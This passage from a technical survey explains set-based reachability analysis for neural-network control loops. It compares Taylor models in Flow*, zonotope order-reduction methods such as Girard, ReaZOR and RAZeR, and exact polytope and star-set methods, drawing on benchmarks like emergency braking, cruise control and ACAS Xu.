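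The program therefore has to reset the list from time to time, by enclosing all of its contents in one box and starting again. This is the crudest kind of order reduction, but it happens infrequently. For the plant that turns the plane by 45 degrees, if each step adds a remainder box of half-width δ, plain intervals give a half-width of 2,470δ after 20 steps. Symbolic remainders give 24δ without a reset, and 42δ with a reset every five steps.

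*POLAR* and its successor later used the same technique inside neural networks, with one matrix per layer. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) describes a variant that turns a remainder into a new polynomial variable once it exceeds a threshold. This preserves more information, but adding a seventh variable to a degree-4 polynomial raises its maximum number of terms from 210 to 330.

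### Experiments with Flow*

Chen and colleagues applied Taylor models to systems that switch between modes, first with a prototype in 2012 and then with the tool Flow*. A higher degree adds terms but can make the remainder much smaller. In a small example from 2012, they approximate the function x₁e^(-x₂) + 2x₂ sin x₁, with both variables between -1 and 1, by a degree-3 model with three terms and a remainder of [-1, 1]. Raising the degree to 4 adds two terms and shrinks the remainder to [-0.1, 0.1].

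Their 2012 benchmarks do not isolate this effect, because they ran each one at a single degree. Two four-variable models of insulin control, run at degree 9, took 30 and 36 minutes and over 400 megabytes of memory. A twelve-variable aircraft collision model, run at degree 3, took 27 seconds and 3 megabytes, but it also needed far fewer steps. The method failed on a twelve-variable model of blood vessel growth unless the time step was as short as 10⁻⁸.

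Flow\*, a tool published by Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan in 2013, chooses the degree of its Taylor models automatically. The user sets the largest acceptable remainder for a step and a range of degrees. If the remainder is too wide, Flow\* raises the degree by one for the variables responsible, and then for the others if necessary. Once the remainder is acceptable, it lowers the degrees to the smallest that keep it acceptable. A variable that only counts time can stay at degree 1.

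On a nonlinear navigation benchmark, the computation took 567 seconds with a fixed degree of 4 and steps of 0.01. Adapting the step size reduced the time to 117 seconds, while adapting the degree between 3 and 6 instead reduced it to 61 seconds. The corresponding times for one insulin model were 1,655, 382 and 212 seconds. Chen and colleagues conclude that adapting the degree helps more than adapting the step size. However, the runs with adaptive degrees also used longer fixed steps, of 0.05 and 0.04, which weakens this evidence. All the runs proved their safety properties, but the comparison does not report the widths of the computed enclosures.

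In a separate test in the same paper, the final set for the Lorenz system was 1.08 wide, of which the remainder accounted for less than 0.0005. For a nine-variable biological model, the set was 1.42 wide and the remainder accounted for less than 0.1. VNODE-LP, an interval-based tool, produced sets of mostly similar width, but only after Chen and colleagues had divided the initial sets into small pieces. Even then, it failed or took more than an hour on four of ten instances. Flow* completed all ten in 8 seconds to 15 minutes without dividing the initial sets.

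Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám (2015) ran a later version, Flow\* 1.2, on a nonlinear circuit model with two to twelve state variables, and their results include cutoffs. The maximum number of terms in their table is for one state variable at the highest degree allowed, excluding time.

| State variables | Degree | Maximum terms | Cutoff | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 6 | 28 | 10⁻¹² | 1.4 |
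| 4 | 3 to 6 | 210 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 56 |
| 6 | 4 | 210 | 10⁻⁸ | 73 |
| 8 | 4 | 495 | 10⁻⁸ | 176 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,001 | 10⁻⁷ | 205 |
| 12 | 4 | 1,820 | 10⁻⁷ | 402 |

From six to twelve variables, the number of possible coefficients for the whole state grows 17-fold, but the running time grows only 5.5-fold. The cutoff probably accounts for part of the difference, but the circuit is also sparse, since each equation involves only neighbouring variables, and the step sizes changed between runs. Chen and colleagues advise raising the cutoff for systems with more than six variables, and generally prefer a higher degree with long steps to a lower degree with short ones. They did not vary the cutoff alone or report the widths of these sets, so the precision lost to the cutoff is unknown.

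Even with cutoffs, the number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of variables. At degree 4, a system with 30 variables has up to 46,376 terms per variable. In 2016, Chen and Sankaranarayanan split such systems into smaller groups of variables and treated the influence of the other groups as a bounded disturbance. A group of ten variables has at most 1,001 terms per variable at that degree, but the split discards some of the links between groups. Together with their technique for limiting the accumulation of remainders, this let them handle benchmarks with 7 to 30 variables. In their later survey, they still reported that set-based methods could handle only tens of state variables for nonlinear systems, compared with more than a billion for linear ones.

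## Zonotope reduction methods compared, 2017 to 2026

Order reduction matters more with a neural controller because the zonotope gains generators from the network as well as the plant. The linear part of each layer maps a zonotope exactly. The ReLU is also exact for a neuron whose input has the same sign over the whole set, since it either leaves the value unchanged or replaces it with zero. Only an unstable neuron, whose input can be negative or positive over the set, needs an approximation.

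### One new generator per unstable neuron

Suppose the input x of an unstable neuron lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The program replaces ReLU(x) with a straight line λx plus an error. For a slope λ between 0 and 1, the error ReLU(x) - λx is 0 at x = 0 and rises to -λl at the lower end and (1 - λ)u at the upper end. The range of the error is narrowest when these two values are equal, which gives

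λ = u / (u - l)

The error then lies between 0 and 2μ, where μ = -ul / (2(u - l)), so the program encloses the neuron's output by

λx + μ + μβ, with β between -1 and 1

Here β is a new factor that belongs to this neuron alone. It adds one generator to the zonotope, with μ in the neuron's coordinate and zeros elsewhere.

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) works through a layer with two neurons whose inputs range over [0, 2] and [-1, 1]. The first neuron is stable and adds no generator. The second, with slope 1/2 and μ = 1/4, adds one, so a zonotope that enters the layer with two generators leaves with three. The enclosure includes outputs from -0.5 to 1 for the second neuron, although a ReLU never returns a negative number.

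The state and the control input share their factors, so the program can add their generators column by column. This keeps much of the link between them that a Minkowski sum would drop. The new generators remain, however, and they accumulate. Take a plant with six state variables, an initial box with six generators, a controller with 20 unstable neurons at every step, and an error box that adds six generators per step for disturbances and nonlinear terms. After 50 control steps, the zonotope has

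6 + 50 × (20 + 6) = 1,306

generators, which is an order of about 218. Without the controller's neurons, it would have 306 generators and an order of 51.

The program has to send every generator through every layer at every step, and Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) point out in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* that the time this takes is proportional to the number of generators. Memory is not the problem, since storing 1,306 generators takes fewer than 8,000 numbers. If the program holds the order at 10, Girard's method replaces 32 generators with a box described by six at each step. For the plant alone, it would replace only 12.

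The excess from these reductions also loosens the network's enclosure at the next step. Doubling the range of a neuron's input doubles μ, and a wider range can make stable neurons unstable, which adds generators.

### Comparing single reductions

In 2017 Kopetzki and colleagues added PCA and clustering methods to the boxing and parallelotope methods of the 2000s. In 2018 Yang and Scott published a comparison of reduction techniques in *Automatica*. These methods all enclose a zonotope tightly, regardless of how the program will use the result.

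Balakhnov, Savin and Klimchik (2023), in *Robust Explicit Model Predictive Control for Hybrid Linear Systems with Parameter Uncertainties*, compared seven reduction methods on sets from a real control problem, a pendulum that can hit an elastic wall. For each zonotope in the sequence from a finished controller design, they computed the next set under four versions of the uncertain plant and enclosed the results in a single zonotope. They reduced this zonotope with each method and measured how much volume the reduction added.

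The methods of Girard, Combastel and Scott, two of Althoff's volume-minimising methods, and PCA all added 0.673% or 0.674% on average, and at most 1.995%. Balakhnov and colleagues' own method, ReaZOR, added 0.675% on average and at most 1.981%. They conclude that the shape of the sets rather than the choice of method determines the error, and suggest choosing a method on other grounds.

This is good evidence for that pendulum, but it may not apply much beyond it. The system has only two state variables, and every method added little volume, so the methods could not differ much. Each zonotope came from the controller design rather than from the previous reduction, so errors could not build up.

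ReaZOR shows why this matters. Balakhnov and colleagues wanted a reduction that they could write into a convex optimisation problem, so ReaZOR chooses generators by their position in the list, regardless of length. It boxes the last ones and moves the box to the front of the list, which pushes the generators it kept towards the back. In their example, ReaZOR reduces the generators (4, 4), (2, 1), (2, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 1) to four by boxing the last three. Girard's method can make the same choice, because three generators tie for second place in its ranking. If the next step adds a generator (1, 1) and the program reduces the set to four generators again, the areas are as follows.

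| | No reduction | Girard | ReaZOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first reduction | 116 | 216 | 216 |
| After the second reduction | 132 | 292 | 396 |

A test that stopped after the first reduction would show the two methods as equal. At the second, Girard's method keeps the long diagonal generator (4, 4), while ReaZOR replaces it with axis-aligned generators, so ReaZOR's set becomes an axis-aligned box.

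Tests that reduce each random zonotope once and compare volumes do not measure the over-approximation that boxing causes in later steps, because they apply no linear map after the reduction. Random sets also lack the shapes that earlier reductions produce, such as the axis-aligned generators that boxing adds, so a method that does well on them could still do badly on its own output.

### How few generators are enough

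Reis and Rothvoss (2026) proved in *Linear-size ℓ₁ sparsifiers* that a constant times d/ε² generators are enough to approximate any zonotope in d dimensions to within a factor of 1 ± ε, however many generators it has. Talagrand's 1990 bound, the best until then, was larger by a factor of log d. Methods that only select and rescale existing generators need about d/ε² of them for some zonotopes, so the new bound is the best possible for these methods, apart from the constant, unless ε is very small. The proof does not give a practical algorithm, because computing the smaller zonotope this way takes time proportional to 2ᵐ for m generators.

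Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe a reduction that keeps slightly more generators but is practical to compute. It runs in polynomial time and needs about d log d / ε² generators to approximate the original zonotope within a factor of 1 + ε. It uses an algorithm by Cohen and Peng that samples generators at random, favouring the important ones, and rescales those it picks to make up for the rest.

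These bounds are of limited use for control loops. If the unknown constant were 1, six state variables would need about 1,075 generators for ε = 0.1 and about 107,500 for ε = 0.01. The loop above has only 1,306 generators after 50 steps, so the bound would guarantee a small reduction in generators at ε = 0.1 and none at ε = 0.01. A particular zonotope may still need far fewer generators than the worst case.

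The factor can also compound. If every reduction enlarges the set by a factor of 1.01 in each direction, 50 reductions can enlarge it by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64, which in six dimensions multiplies the volume by about 20. For a linear loop this is an upper limit, because disturbances that enter late go through fewer reductions. A neural loop can exceed this limit, because larger sets also loosen the enclosure of the network.

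The sampled zonotope also has the promised accuracy only with high probability, while a safety proof needs a guaranteed enclosure. The program can scale the sample up by 1 + ε, but it would still have to check that the result contains the original zonotope. Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact test can be much faster than listing the corners of a zonotope. A zonotope with 1,306 generators in six dimensions can have about 6 × 10¹³ corners. A linear program is faster and proves containment when it succeeds, but it can fail even when one zonotope contains the other.

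Fu (2026), in *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression*, compresses zonotopes deterministically by merging generators that point in similar directions. Fu developed the method to compare probability distributions, and its running time grows exponentially with the dimension. Fu lists as an open problem whether a deterministic algorithm can match the small random construction in polynomial time.

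### Choosing a method by looking ahead

In practice, programs still use boxing and absorption, which always return a true enclosure. Recent work has tried to choose between them at each step. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, treat the choice as a control problem of its own. Whenever the zonotope exceeds its size limit, their program does the following:

1. Simulate several future steps with different sequences of reduction methods, and once with no reduction.
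2. Compare the box around each resulting zonotope with the box around the unreduced one.
3. Apply the first method from the sequence with the smallest error.
4. Search again when the next reduction is due.

The program has to look ahead because boxing does not change the widths of the enclosing box until a later step. Four methods over five steps give 1,024 possible sequences, so the program keeps only the best four partial sequences at each step and considers at most 16 continuations.

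The application is a monitor that checks, while a robot arm is moving, whether the arm could have entered a forbidden region. In simulations of an arm with five joints, switching between methods gave fewer false alarms than always using the same one. Every method encloses the original set, so a poor choice can cause a false alarm but not a missed violation. The search was too slow for realistic use, so Krsmanović and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate its choices.

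A later method, RAZeR, replaced the search with two formulas. The first is the cost of boxing a generator g before the next linear map M, which the section on early reductions gave. The second is the cost of absorbing g into a basis T:

‖ |M T| |r| ‖₁ - ‖ M g ‖₁, where r = T⁻¹g

RAZeR absorbs each generator when doing so enlarges the set less than boxing it would. If too many generators remain, it reduces the rest with Girard's method. The table applies the formulas to the six-generator example from that section, with basis vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) and a 45-degree rotation as the next map.

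| Generator | Cost of boxing | Cost of absorbing | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.14 | Absorbing |
| (0.3, -0.3) | 0.42 | 1.27 | Boxing |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0 | Absorbing |
| (0.1, -0.2) | 0.14 | 0.57 | Boxing |

At order 2 the program can keep four generators, so it absorbs only two and leaves the other two unchanged. After the turn, the half-widths of the enclosing box add up to 0.14 more than without reduction, compared with 1.13 more if all four had been boxed.

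Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR on eleven nonlinear scenarios, all plants without neural controllers, at orders 3, 5, 10 and 20. RAZeR completed all 44 runs, Girard's method 43, Combastel's 39, PCA 18 and Scott's absorption method only 9. In the other runs, the set grew until the analysis failed.

Absorption did poorly here even though it clearly beat boxing in the earlier example, a single reduction to order 2. It works well while the basis vectors are roughly perpendicular. Over many steps, the basis can become slanted, and absorbing into it then adds more and more excess. The predictive program tended to absorb until this excess had built up and then switch to boxing, which makes the basis perpendicular again.

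The table below gives the final size of the computed set in three scenarios, where smaller is tighter. LALO-W05 models enzyme activity, JET models a jet engine, and GENE is another benchmark from the same test. The last column shows a variant of RAZeR that does not use the next map and estimates the error from boxing a generator as a fixed fraction of its length, here 0.1.

| Scenario and order | Girard | Combastel | PCA | Scott | RAZeR | RAZeR without map |
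|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LALO-W05, 3 | 1.69 | Failed | Failed | Failed | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| LALO-W05, 20 | 0.0605 | 0.124 | Failed | Failed | 0.0418 | 0.062 |
| GENE, 3 | 0.111 | 0.113 | Failed | Failed | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| GENE, 20 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.667 | 0.459 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| JET, 3 | Failed | Failed | 0.105 | 0.0276 | 0.159 | 0.0433 |
| JET, 20 | 0.0269 | 0.0738 | 0.0252 | 0.0269 | 0.0319 | 0.0283 |

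Across all combinations, RAZeR matched or beat the best of the four fixed methods in 82% of cases and took about 10% longer on average. This comparison is demanding because a user would not know in advance which fixed method was best. The benefit of a higher order varied widely. Raising the order from 3 to 20 shrank Girard's final set by a factor of 28 on LALO-W05, but by less than 4% on GENE.

RAZeR did worse on JET and on ROBE, a model of a chemical reaction. On JET at order 3, its set was almost six times as large as the one from Scott's method, which failed in most other scenarios. On ROBE at order 3, its set was 7.5 times as large as the one from Combastel's method. Krsmanović and colleagues attribute these larger sets to inaccurate predictions of the next map. The variant without the map did much better at order 3 in both scenarios, which supports this explanation. However, the variant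 needs a well-chosen fraction, since higher values led to more failed runs.

In many scenarios, RAZeR matched or beat a version of the predictive search adapted to these benchmarks, although it looks only one step ahead. On average, it was five times faster than a one-step search and 100 times faster than a five-step search.

These gains may not carry over to neural loops, where the next map depends on the slopes of the network's neurons. Those slopes change with the set, so the map might be harder to predict than in the scenarios tested. Poor predictions probably also caused RAZeR's worst results.

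### Raising the order

A better reduction method can remove only the excess that reduction causes. Fingerhut and colleagues examined this with networks they had trained to predict a system's next state. Their program feeds each computed set back into the network, so the network replaces the plant and there is no controller. They reduced the zonotopes to order 20 with Girard's method after every step and compared the zonotopes' size with that of sampled states.

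For a system of two connected water tanks, the results depended strongly on the network's depth. With three layers, the zonotope went from 1.3 to 4.3 times the size of the sampled set within 33 steps. With eight layers, the zonotope's median size passed 10⁶ after 11 steps and reached 2.9 × 10³⁷ after 30, while the sampled set shrank by a factor of more than 10,000. In 19 of the 60 runs, the zonotope's size stayed below 10.

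Fingerhut and colleagues then repeated the test on eight-layer networks for the tanks and a pendulum, with orders of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. Raising the order from 20 to 200 made the sets about ten times smaller after 20 steps, and almost all of this gain came by order 100. However, for both systems, the zonotope first became more than 100 times larger than the sampled set at the same median step at every order.

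Reduction therefore made the sets larger but probably did not cause them to diverge. If it were the main cause, doubling the order from 100 to 200 should have made a clear difference. Even order 200 involves some reduction, however, since it allows only 400 generators with two state variables.

The more likely cause is the error from enclosing the activation functions, which accumulates from layer to layer. In a separate test on a simpler function, one pass through eight-layer networks gave zonotopes 1.44 times as large as the sampled output. If every step enlarged the set by that factor, the error would compound to a factor of about 1,500 over 20 steps. α-CROWN, a method that optimises its bounds on the network, came within 0.3% of the sampled size in the same test, but took about 1,800 times as long as propagating plain intervals.

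In a neural control loop, the network computes only the control input, and a stable plant can damp some of the network's error. The divergence may therefore be milder than in these tests, where the whole state passes through the network at every step. If a loop diverges in this way, a higher order will make the sets somewhat smaller, but stopping the growth requires a tighter enclosure of the network.

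## Exact polytopes and star sets for ReLU loops, 2017 to 2020

A program can compute the exact output set of a ReLU network by cutting the input set wherever a neuron switches on or off. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, showed how to do this one layer at a time. When a polytope enters a layer of n neurons, each neuron's input is either positive or not, so there are 2ⁿ possible sign patterns. The points that produce a given pattern satisfy the polytope's own inequalities plus one more per neuron, so they form a smaller polytope. Within it, the layer is a single linear function plus a constant, because it keeps the same entries and replaces the others with zero at every point. Such a function maps a polytope to a polytope, so the layer's output is a union of polytopes. The method then repeats the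 calculation for each of these polytopes at the next layer.

Applying a ReLU to each coordinate of the square where both coordinates lie between -1 and 1 produces four pieces. The quarter where both coordinates are positive stays where it is, the quarter where both are negative collapses to the origin, and the other two flatten into line segments on the axes. The unchanged quarter already contains the other three pieces, so a program that needed only the network's set of outputs could delete them. In a control loop it has to keep them, because each piece corresponds to different states of the plant.

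The 2017 algorithm goes through every sign pattern for every polytope. A layer of 20 neurons has 1,048,576 patterns, and nearly all of them are usually empty. With two inputs, for example, 20 lines cut the plane into at most 211 regions.

### One neuron at a time

Later programs avoid the empty patterns by handling the neurons one after another. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, describe an operation of this kind. After applying the layer's weights and biases, the program does the following for neuron i on each piece:

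1. Find the smallest and largest values, l and u, of the neuron's input xᵢ over the piece.
2. If l ≥ 0, leave the piece unchanged.
3. If u ≤ 0, set coordinate i to zero throughout the piece.
4. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, so make two copies of the piece. Add the inequality xᵢ ≥ 0 to one copy. Add xᵢ ≤ 0 to the other and set its coordinate i to zero. Pass both on to the next neuron.

Only unstable neurons create new pieces. If every neuron is unstable on every piece, a network with N neurons turns one piece into 2^N. At the next control step, each of those can split into 2^N again, so the worst case after T steps is 2^(NT). For the cruise-control benchmark, with 100 neurons and 50 steps, this bound is 2^5000, a number with 1,506 digits. Real networks produce far fewer pieces, but even if each piece splits into only a few at each step, the total grows quickly.

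### Polytopes in the loop

In 2018, *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* extended the layer-by-layer method to closed loops. At each step, the program sends all the current polytopes through the network, combines the resulting control inputs with the states, and starts again with the longer list. Because the list soon becomes too long to handle, the paper's example replaces the polytopes with their convex hull after every step.

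That example is tiny, with a two-variable plant that alternates between two linear modes and a network of four hidden neurons. Over 5 steps, the hulls do not intersect the unsafe region, which proves the loop safe for those steps. Over 10 steps they do, so the answer is "unknown", although none of 400 simulated runs enters the region.

The 2018 formula is exact, but a program that uses it must preserve the pairing of states and control inputs for its result to be exact too. The next state is A x + B f(x), where both terms use the same x, but the network analysis returns a list of polytopes of control inputs with no record of which states produced which inputs. A program that adds the sets for the two terms by a Minkowski sum gets the excess described in the opening section, even if each set is exact. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement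 Learning Control*, identify this as the reason polytope methods become conservative in loops.

Polytopes can in principle preserve the dependence between the state and the network's output if the program carries the state through the network as extra coordinates. Every linear map then acts on polytopes of higher dimension, and linear maps were already the bottleneck. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *NNV*, a paper on their MATLAB verification tool of that name, that the polytope method constantly converts between inequalities and corners, which takes a lot of computation.

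### Star sets

Star sets solve both problems. Bak and Duggirala had used them in 2017 for large linear systems without networks. A star set, or star, is a polytope written as a centre c plus a combination of basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, whose coefficients obey linear inequalities:

Θ = { c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d }

If the inequalities only keep each coefficient between -1 and 1, the star is a zonotope. With further inequalities, it can represent any bounded polytope. If V is the matrix whose columns are the basis vectors, the two operations that exact splitting needs are:

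- **Linear map, Wx + b.** The centre becomes Wc + b and the basis becomes WV. The inequalities stay the same.
- **Cut by an inequality, hx ≤ g.** The centre and basis stay the same. The list of inequalities gains one entry, (hV)α ≤ g - hc.

The linear map works for any matrix, including the one that sets a coordinate to zero. That matrix has no inverse, so applying it to a polytope stored as inequalities requires a projection, which is slow to compute.

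Stars also keep each control input attached to its state. The program writes both in terms of the same coefficients, as x = c + Vα and u = c′ + V′α. The inequalities on the control star include those of the state star, plus the ones that the network added, so they pick out exactly the states that lead to these inputs. The next state is then

Ax + Bu = (Ac + Bc′) + (AV + BV′)α

with the inequalities of the control star. The program adds the basis vectors column by column, so it does not need a Minkowski sum.

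In the opening section's example, the initial set was a square, the network was f(x) = ReLU(x₁), and its output was added to the second coordinate. As a star, the square has its centre at the origin, basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between -1 and 1. The neuron's input is α₁, which can have either sign, so the program splits the star into the same two exact pieces as before. Where α₁ ≥ 0, the control input is α₁ and the next state is (α₁, α₂ + α₁), which gives the slanted parallelogram. Where α₁ ≤ 0, the control input is zero and the state stays at (α₁, α₂), which gives the rectangle.

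The coefficients still describe the starting state after several steps. If a star later overlaps the unsafe region, adding the region's inequalities to the star gives every starting state in that piece that leads to a violation. In a test on a single network with no loop, 60 of 421 stars overlapped the unsafe region, and Tran and colleagues assembled the complete set of violating inputs from them in about a second.

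### Inequalities and linear programs

In the plane, describing a set as a star takes more numbers than listing its corners. The two stars in the example take 42 numbers, compared with 16 for their corners. But in 12 dimensions, a box takes 468 numbers as a star and 49,152 as a list of corners.

The number of basis vectors does not grow if the plant has no disturbances, whereas the zonotope method of the last section adds a generator for every unstable neuron. The number of stars does grow, and so does the list of inequalities in each star. Every split adds one inequality to each resulting star, so a star can gain up to N inequalities per control step. Many of them later become redundant, but identifying those requires solving linear programs.

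Star-set analysis also needs linear programs to find the range of each neuron's input. For a zonotope, adding up absolute values gives the exact range. For a star, the inequalities may exclude the extreme combinations of coefficients, so finding the range takes two linear programs, one to minimise the input and one to maximise it, subject to all the inequalities. With 100 neurons, that can mean 200 linear programs per star at every control step, and they get larger as the inequalities accumulate. The pseudocode in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* reduces this work by finding the ranges once per layer, before any splitting. But it can then split a star on a neuron that an earlier split in the same layer has already made stable.

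A verifier can often determine the sign of a neuron's input without solving a linear program. NNV first estimates the input's range from the ranges of the individual coefficients. Suppose the input is 2.5 + α₁ + α₂, with both coefficients between -1 and 1. The estimate runs from 0.5 to 4.5, so the neuron is stable whatever other inequalities the star has. If the input is 1.5 + α₁ + α₂, the estimate runs from -0.5 to 3.5, which leaves the sign undetermined. If the star also has the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≥ -1, a linear program finds that the true minimum is 0.5 and avoids a needless split. *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks* describes a similar filter, which stores a zonotope around each star and computes the first estimate from it.

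Even with all these linear programs, stars were much faster than polytopes. Tran and colleagues compared the two on 17 verification problems for ACAS Xu, a family of networks that issue collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. Both methods ran on 90 processor cores. The polytope method reached its one-hour limit on seven of the problems. The star method solved all 17, taking between 6 seconds and 25 minutes on each, and was more than 70 times faster on average.

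### Two loops on the same interval

Stars reduce the computation needed to process each piece, but they do not reduce the number of pieces. Two loops, each with one state variable that starts in the interval [-1, 1], show what determines that number. For both loops, the program retests the range of every neuron on every star.

The first loop is x′ = 1 - 2|x|, where x′ is the next state. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), a network with two neurons can compute it exactly. The initial star has centre 0, one basis vector of length 1, and a coefficient α between -1 and 1.

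The input of the first neuron is α, so the program splits the star at zero. The second neuron then has a fixed sign on each half, so it causes no further split. The next state is 1 - 2α where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, and 1 + 2α where -1 ≤ α ≤ 0. Both expressions cover the whole interval [-1, 1], so the program now holds two copies of that interval. Both contain zero, so both split at the next step, and the number of copies keeps doubling, reaching 2ᵏ after k steps.

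The other loop is x′ = 0.5x + 0.25 ReLU(x). Here too the program splits the initial star at zero. The positive half becomes 0.75α, which lies between 0 and 0.75, and the negative half becomes 0.5α, which lies between -0.5 and 0. From then on, neither star has points on both sides of zero, so the neuron is stable on each and the program never splits a star again.

| Steps | Stars, x′ = 1 - 2\|x\| | Reachable set | Stars, x′ = 0.5x + 0.25 ReLU(x) | Reachable set |
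|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | [-1, 1] | 2 | [-0.5, 0.75] |
| 2 | 4 | [-1, 1] | 2 | [-0.25, 0.563] |
| 10 | 1,024 | [-1, 1] | 2 | [-0.001, 0.056] |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | [-1, 1] | 2 | [-0.000001, 0.003] |

The reachable set is a single interval in every row, so its shape does not affect the number of stars. The number depends on how often the computed sets cross a switching surface, the set of states where some neuron's input is zero. In the first loop, the plant stretches each half back to full width, so it always crosses zero again. In the other loop, each half stays on its own side of zero as it shrinks towards it.

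The worst-case formula does not distinguish the loops well. For 20 steps, it gives 2⁴⁰ stars for the two-neuron loop, about a million times the true number, and 2²⁰ for the one-neuron loop, which actually has 2.

After 20 steps, each star in the first loop also has 22 inequalities on its single coefficient, only two of which are needed. If the program replaced all the stars with one interval after every step, it would get the same reachable set in both loops. It would lose the record of which starting states lead to which reachable states, but it needs that record only to trace a violation back to its starting states.

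Starting from a smaller set delays the growth. If the first loop starts from the interval [0.30, 0.31], the set doubles in width at every step but first contains zero after seven steps, when it is [-0.68, 0.60]. One star is enough until the eighth step, when the program splits it and the number of stars starts to grow. An exact analysis can therefore work well for a small initial set and a short horizon, even when it would fail on the same loop with a larger set.

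### The emergency braking study

The main closed-loop test of exact stars in this period was the 2019 study by Tran and colleagues, in which a car approaching a stationary obstacle must brake in time. The plant is linear, with distance and speed as its two state variables and a control step of 1/15 second. A network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning in a driving simulator, chooses the braking force. Another network, with 80 neurons, converts this force and the car's speed into an acceleration.

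Because the conversion network needs both the braking force and the speed, a method that loses the link between them has to include impossible combinations of the two. The polytope and interval methods lost this link, and their sets became too conservative after only two steps.

Tran and colleagues ran two versions of the star method from a small initial set, with distances between 97 and 97.5 metres and speeds between 25.2 and 25.5 metres per second. The exact version kept every star. The approximate version split stars exactly inside the networks but enclosed all the resulting states in one box, because the convex hull of many stars takes too long to compute. That box was the only star used in the next step. The table gives the total running times in seconds on a computer with four processors.

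| Control steps | Exact | One box per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 10.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 163 | 42.9 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 400 | 64.0 | 6.3 |
| 40 | 532 | 83.3 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 831 | 104 | 8.0 |

The approximate version takes about 2 seconds per step throughout. The exact version averages 30 seconds per step over the last ten steps, about 14 times as long. Tran and colleagues plot a rising number of stars, and these times suggest dozens at most rather than thousands. The times are only a rough guide to the number of stars, because the exact version's time per step fell from 24 seconds between steps 20 and 30 to 13 seconds over the next ten, even though the algorithm never discards a star.

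Either way, the number stayed far below the worst case and did not double at every step as it does in the loop x′ = 1 - 2|x|. The braking loop seems to lie between the two small examples, with sets that occasionally cross a switching surface.

The box added very little error. Tran and colleagues measured the error by comparing the upper and lower bounds on each variable with those of the exact set and taking the largest difference. This difference was almost zero for the first 45 steps and very small for the last five. The measure does not detect corners that the box adds without changing the bounds, but any such corners would have loosened the bounds at later steps, and those bounds barely loosened.

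This is good evidence that exact analysis was unnecessary for this loop, but weaker evidence about loops in general. The plant has only two state variables, and the initial set is half a metre wide. The 50-step horizon also covers less than half of the manoeuvre, since the car took 128 steps to stop in a simulated run from a similar starting state. Tran and colleagues consider 30 steps enough at this speed, because the car could stop within that time under full braking.

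Exact sets may not give an exact answer about safety. The safety condition compares the estimated time to a collision with the time needed to stop, and this comparison is nonlinear in the state. The program bounds the two times separately and compares their worst values, which may come from different states. The condition still held for all 60 steps checked.

### Cruise control and larger networks

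In the same study, Tran and colleagues applied stars to a cruise-control system with six state variables. Its plant is nonlinear, so the analysis can no longer be exact. The program finds the controller's outputs by exact splitting, then encloses the plant's motion with CORA's zonotope methods. They tested four controllers over 50 control steps, each with ten intervals for the lead car's initial position.

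| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Intervals verified, out of 10 | Seconds per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 9 | 210 to 265 |
| 5 × 20 | 10 | 289 to 360 |
| 7 × 20 | 7 | 393 to 598 |
| 10 × 20 | 5 | 1,762 to 3,852 |

All the other answers were "uncertain". Random simulations found no violation in those cases, so the larger controllers may be safe there and the computed sets may be too wide. The running time rises much faster than the number of neurons. The largest controller has just over three times as many neurons as the smallest and took 8 to 16 times as long.

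### Parallel cores

Each star can be processed independently, so a program can distribute the stars over many processor cores. On one of the ACAS Xu problems, the exact star method took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten, a nearly tenfold speedup. With 90 cores it took 31 seconds, only about 25 times faster than with one.

Extra cores help much less when the number of stars keeps doubling than when it is large but fixed. In the loop x′ = 1 - 2|x|, even a perfect 90-fold speed-up would let the program reach only six more control steps in the same time.

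### Splitting inside the network, boxes between steps

After these experiments, the developers mostly kept exact splitting for the network but dropped it for the loop as a whole. For linear plants in discrete time, NNV offers both an exact version and one that uses a single box per step. Its 2020 evaluation of a cruise-control loop uses the box version, which the paper recommends for speed. The exact version remains useful for constructing the complete set of unsafe starting states.

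Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, in *Case Study*, used the same combination for an underwater vehicle that must steer around an obstacle. Their loop contains three networks in a row, with 184 hidden neurons in total. The first stands in for the sonar, the second chooses a manoeuvre and the third converts it into commands. The program computes the exact output of each network, then encloses the vehicle's possible states in one box per step because the number of sets would otherwise grow too fast. The initial set extends only 0.0001 either side of the starting value in each of the eight state variables. In three of four scenarios, the computed sets stayed clear of the obstacle for up to 30 seconds. In the other, the vehicle started close to the obstacle and heading towards it, and the sets overlapped the unsafe region after 11 seconds, so the result was inconclusive.

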